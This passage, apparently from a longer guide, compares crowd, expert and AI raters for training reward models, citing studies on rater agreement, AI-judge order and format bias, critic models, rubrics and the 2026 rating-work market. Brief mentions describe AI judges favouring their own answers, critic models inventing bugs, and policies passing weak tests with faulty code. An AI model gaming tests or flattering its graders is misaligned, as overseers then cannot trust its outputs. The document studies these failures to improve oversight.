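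After the team removed outlying labels, the specialists were no more consistent than the general raters. Weighted kappa was 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science and math, and 0.897 for code. But removing so many labels would hide most differences in raw agreement.

The team also trained separate reward models on each part of the data and tested whether the models picked the correct answer on the benchmarks RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

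| Labels used for training | RM-Bench, math | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| General raters only | 79.8% | 63.1% | 59.5% |
| Science and math specialists only | 79.9% | 68.5% | 66.7% |
| Software engineers only | 71.4% | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| All three | 84.5% | 69.3% | 66.7% |

The reward model trained on software engineers' labels scored lowest on JudgeBench's coding problems, but it trailed the one trained on general raters' labels by only two of the 42 problems. Wang and colleagues suggest that their own instructions were responsible, since these asked the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmarks score only correctness. When a wrong answer in RM-Bench was longer or more elaborately formatted than the right one, the model trained on engineers' labels chose correctly 52.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the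 one trained on general raters' labels.

This shows that hiring people who can find a bug isn't enough if the instructions also reward neat comments, although it isn't a clean test of expertise because the parts of the dataset differ in size and prompts. A developer who mainly needs working code should ask raters about correctness separately, or run the code.

### AI feedback against human feedback

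AI feedback replaces the human rater with a language model. The developer gives the model a prompt, two answers and a description of what makes an answer good, and asks which answer is better. The rest of the training can stay the same.

In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained one policy on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts and another on choices by Google's PaLM 2 model. People preferred summaries from the policy trained on human feedback to those from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model 73% of the time, and summaries from the policy trained on AI feedback 71% of the time. When people compared the two policies' summaries directly, they preferred each policy's half the time. In a test on dialogue, raters judged 88% of answers harmless after training on AI feedback and 76% after training on human feedback.

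These results strongly support using AI feedback for short summaries and obvious harms, where an ordinary reader can judge the result. They provide less evidence about answers that require expertise, because the final policies were also judged by human evaluators. If an AI rater and a human evaluator both like a confidently stated mistake, this kind of test will count it as a success.

Wang and colleagues argue that datasets labeled by GPT-4 are better than poorly controlled human data but inherit GPT-4's mistakes. GPT-4 picked the better answer 86.0% of the time on RewardBench, well below the best reward models trained on carefully collected human labels. It also tended to favor its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. This 2023 version of GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, so the size of the gap is out of date, but a stronger judge could still prefer its own style.

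AI labels can also be too uniform to substitute for those of many human raters. Dubois and colleagues wanted simulated raters for testing training methods cheaply, so they varied the models and prompts and flipped some labels at random. Their experiments suggest that this noise is important for reproducing the results of training on human choices. A method that works well on more uniform AI labels may do worse with real people.

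#### Biases that AI raters add

AI raters share several biases with people, including a preference for longer responses, and they often pick a clear winner where people are divided. They also have problems of their own. *Whose Gold?* tested three recent open models as judges on 2,500 MultiPref pairs each, showing every pair in both orders. The last two columns cover only pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

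| AI judge | Choice reversed when the order changed | Matched the experts | Matched the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 44.6% | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.5% | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 23.7% | 43.2% | 46.9% |

A judge that always chose the first answer would reverse its choice every time the answers were swapped, so the order had a large influence on all three judges. The standard precaution is to ask twice, once in each order, and keep only the consistent choices. This doubles the cost, which is still tiny, and leaves between 55% and 76% of the pairs.

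Changing the output format had an even larger effect. One judge gave its verdicts both as a single token and inside a short piece of structured text. With everything else the same, the verdicts in the two formats agreed on only 47.2% of 500 pairs. A judge's published accuracy may not hold for a different prompt or format, so developers have to test the exact ones they will use.

All three judges matched the crowd more often than the experts, by about four to seven percentage points. In the study by Yan and colleagues, however, GPT-4 was closer to the better-trained group. The studies used different raters, answers and models, so they don't establish a general rule about whether AI raters resemble experts or the public. *Whose Gold?* suggests that the open models may lean toward the crowd because they were trained on crowdworkers' preferences, but nobody has tested this. Reports that an AI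 judge agrees with humans should specify which group of humans was used for the comparison.

### Helping non-experts judge harder answers

A developer can help non-experts instead of replacing them. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tested a simple version of this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that was often wrong. They did substantially better than people without help and better than the model alone, so they could evidently reject some of its mistakes. But they knew that the model was unreliable, and it hadn't been trained to win their approval.

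In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to help rate code by writing critiques that point out problems. For naturally occurring mistakes in ChatGPT's code, raters preferred the model's critiques to human contractors' critiques 63% of the time. The model also found errors in hundreds of training examples that raters had called flawless.

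The model also sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to reject a correct program. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones. The critiques helped because testing one claim, such as "this function fails on an empty list", is much easier than searching a whole program for faults. A non-programmer couldn't run that test, so critiques do more to help raters who have some relevant skill than to replace that skill.

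Raters may also accept the help without checking it. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, guarded against this while building an AI search system for the social media app RedNote. One group of raters scored answers without seeing any AI analysis. Another saw the AI judge's reasoning and the sources it cited, which helped them spot false statements that sounded plausible. When the groups' scores conflicted, senior experts decided. A conflict can mean that the AI analysis revealed an error the other raters had missed, or that it misled the raters who saw it. The paper doesn't report how much this procedure improved the labels.

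### Sending hard items to experts

Another way to save money is to collect cheap labels for every comparison and pay experts to judge only the difficult ones. Suppose two crowdworkers judge each of 1,000 comparisons and disagree on 28% of them. Sending those 280 to a specialist brings the total cost to about $12,200, compared with $41,700 if the specialist judged all 1,000.

This plan misses mistakes on which the crowdworkers agree. If each is right on 83% of the comparisons and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only about 3%. But if, as in the earlier example, a confident tone misleads each of them 83% of the time on a fifth of the comparisons, both will be wrong on about 16% overall, and the specialist will see none of these. Also sending the specialist a random sample of the agreed items would reveal the problem.

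Developers can also send some items to people and others to AI raters. Miranda, Wang and colleagues did this in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), the project that created MultiPref. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform when trained on different mixtures of human and AI labels, then used it to choose which items people should judge. These mixtures produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests, so sending people only the most extreme cases would not have been the best choice.

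Simple measures of difficulty may not identify the pairs on which experts and crowdworkers disagree either. *Whose Gold?* divided MultiPref's pairs into three groups by the gap in overall quality between the two models. Experts and crowdworkers disagreed about half the time in every group. A developer who sent experts only the pairs from closely matched models would have missed most of these disagreements.

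### From choosing answers to writing rubrics

Since about 2025, AI companies have increasingly paid professionals to write down what a good answer contains. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people in this business for a feature in The Verge, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). He attributes the change to the limits of ratings, which had made chatbots sound intelligent but not reliable enough for much professional work. Programming was an exception, because a computer could check whether code ran, and models could improve by trial and error. No such test existed for a financial analysis, so companies set out to create one.

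The usual product is a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or an AI judge can check one by one. In *HealthBench*, each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A made-up rubric for a question about a child's fever might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says which symptoms need urgent care | 8 | Yes |
| Asks the child's age | 5 | No |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes |
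| Recommends a dangerous dose | −9 | Yes |

The answer earns 1 of 15 possible points. A parent might well have preferred it to a duller answer, because nothing in the writing shows that the dose is wrong.

A rubric also lets an expert's work cover more answers. If a physician earning $250 an hour spends four hours writing a rubric for one prompt, it costs $1,000. If training produces 100 answers to that prompt, that is $10 per answer, about a quarter of the price of the specialist comparison assumed earlier. An AI judge can apply the rubric for very little money.

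In the work Dzieza describes, some people write a difficult request, an ideal answer and a rubric, and others grade the rubrics or use them to grade chatbots. In some projects, the requests must be "stumpers", which current models fail. In others, teams of consultants or lawyers spend days inventing a company, with emails, meeting notes and financial forecasts, so that other workers can write tasks for a model to attempt inside it.

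Mercor's chief executive argues for rubrics over raw text in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. Mercor profits from supplying the people who write rubrics, but there is still a good argument for the change, because a rubric specifies in advance why an answer should win, which a comparison leaves out.

#### How rubrics go wrong

Rubrics still require judgement. Someone has to decide what to include, and a policy can satisfy every item while failing in some way nobody listed. The physicians in *HealthBench* disagreed on yes-or-no criteria, so breaking quality into small questions doesn't guarantee that experts will agree.

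The scores also have to be combined sensibly. If a developer simply averages them, the policy can make up for a false statement by being concise and pleasant. Wu and colleagues avoided this by dividing their criteria into essential ones, such as factual accuracy, and desirable ones, such as putting the main point first. The reward is the product of the two parts:

reward = (geometric mean of essential scores) × (weighted average of desirable scores)

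They add a small constant to each essential score so that a zero doesn't make training unstable. Suppose one answer contains a false claim, so it scores 1, 1 and 0 on three essential criteria, but it scores 1 on all three desirable ones. Another answer is accurate but clumsy, and scores 1 on each essential criterion and 0.4 on each desirable one. The false answer has the higher plain average, 0.83 to 0.70, but with a constant of 0.01 the accurate answer has the higher product, 0.40 to 0.21.

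In a live test on RedNote, the trained system reduced repeated searches by 2.81% and increased the company's measure of useful reading by 1.03%. The test covered the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the reward formula contributed.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can replace rubrics where a program can check the result. Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for tasks such as writing an engaging story, because there is no automatic test for pace, plot or originality. Even in programming, a test suite can't easily measure whether another engineer will be able to read the code.

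### The market for rating work in 2026

The new work has become a large business. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $130 each. Besides writing rubrics, experts grade models' answers. Hornstein and Weinberg describe demand for lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates to do this grading in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

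High hourly pay doesn't guarantee careful labels. Workers told Dzieza that projects stopped without warning and that time limits shrank while requirements grew. One retail specialist's time limit for a task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the software that monitored her screen and used chatbots to help write requests that the chatbots would fail. Her credentials were real, but a language model did part of the work that her employer was selling as verified human expertise. Developers should check how experts do their work as well as their identity and credentials.

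Non-experts still do a lot of rating. One worker in Dzieza's report judged how well a chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable, in conversations that seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing English. In *I Work in Hollywood*, the television writer Ruth Fowler describes scoring chatbot replies from 1 to 5 and justifying each score. Users had asked, for example, whether their feelings were justified, and some replies confidently diagnosed them or their relatives. Fowler was a professional writer with no expertise in mental health, so she was well placed to judge a reply's tone but not its diagnosis.

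Generalists increasingly write material as well as compare answers. For example, Mercor has advertised for generalists to write research questions, answers and evaluation materials. Comparisons are therefore a smaller part of the work than in the InstructGPT project, but there are no public figures on how much smaller.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends crowdworkers for fluency and simple preferences and calls expert annotation "non-negotiable" for safety-critical evaluation. This is a sensible starting point, except on questions of contested values. A law degree doesn't qualify someone to decide how much a chatbot should defer to religious tradition, and an AI judge may only reflect the opinions most common in its training. The relevant raters for such questions are the people who will use the model, and a developer needs to recruit enough of them to see where they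 disagree.

### Which raters to use

The table is for developers who have already tried each option on a few hundred items. AI raters should see every pair in both orders, and someone outside the main group of raters should check a sample of the results.

| Task | Main source of labels | When to bring in others | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style and tone | Non-experts like the intended users, with AI raters for volume | Ask professional writers or editors about specialized genres | Length and flattery win votes |
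| Facts that a supplied source can settle | Non-experts with the source and enough time, helped by AI critiques | Send disagreements and a random sample of agreed items to careful checkers | Raters trust a quotation or critique without reading around it |
| Facts that require specialist knowledge | Experts, or AI raters that experts have tested on the same subject | Use several experts on items that affect important decisions | Confident errors look like good answers |
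| Code | Automatic tests for correctness | Ask engineers about readability, security and missing tests | The policy passes weak tests with faulty code |
| Medicine and law | Rubrics by several professionals, applied by a tested AI judge | Have professionals review high-risk answers directly; ask non-experts whether the answer is clear | A single expert's view becomes the standard, or the rubric omits a danger |
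| Contested values | A varied sample of the people affected, with every label kept | Use experts to explain facts and consequences, and AI only to widen the range of answers | A majority or an AI judge hides real disagreement |
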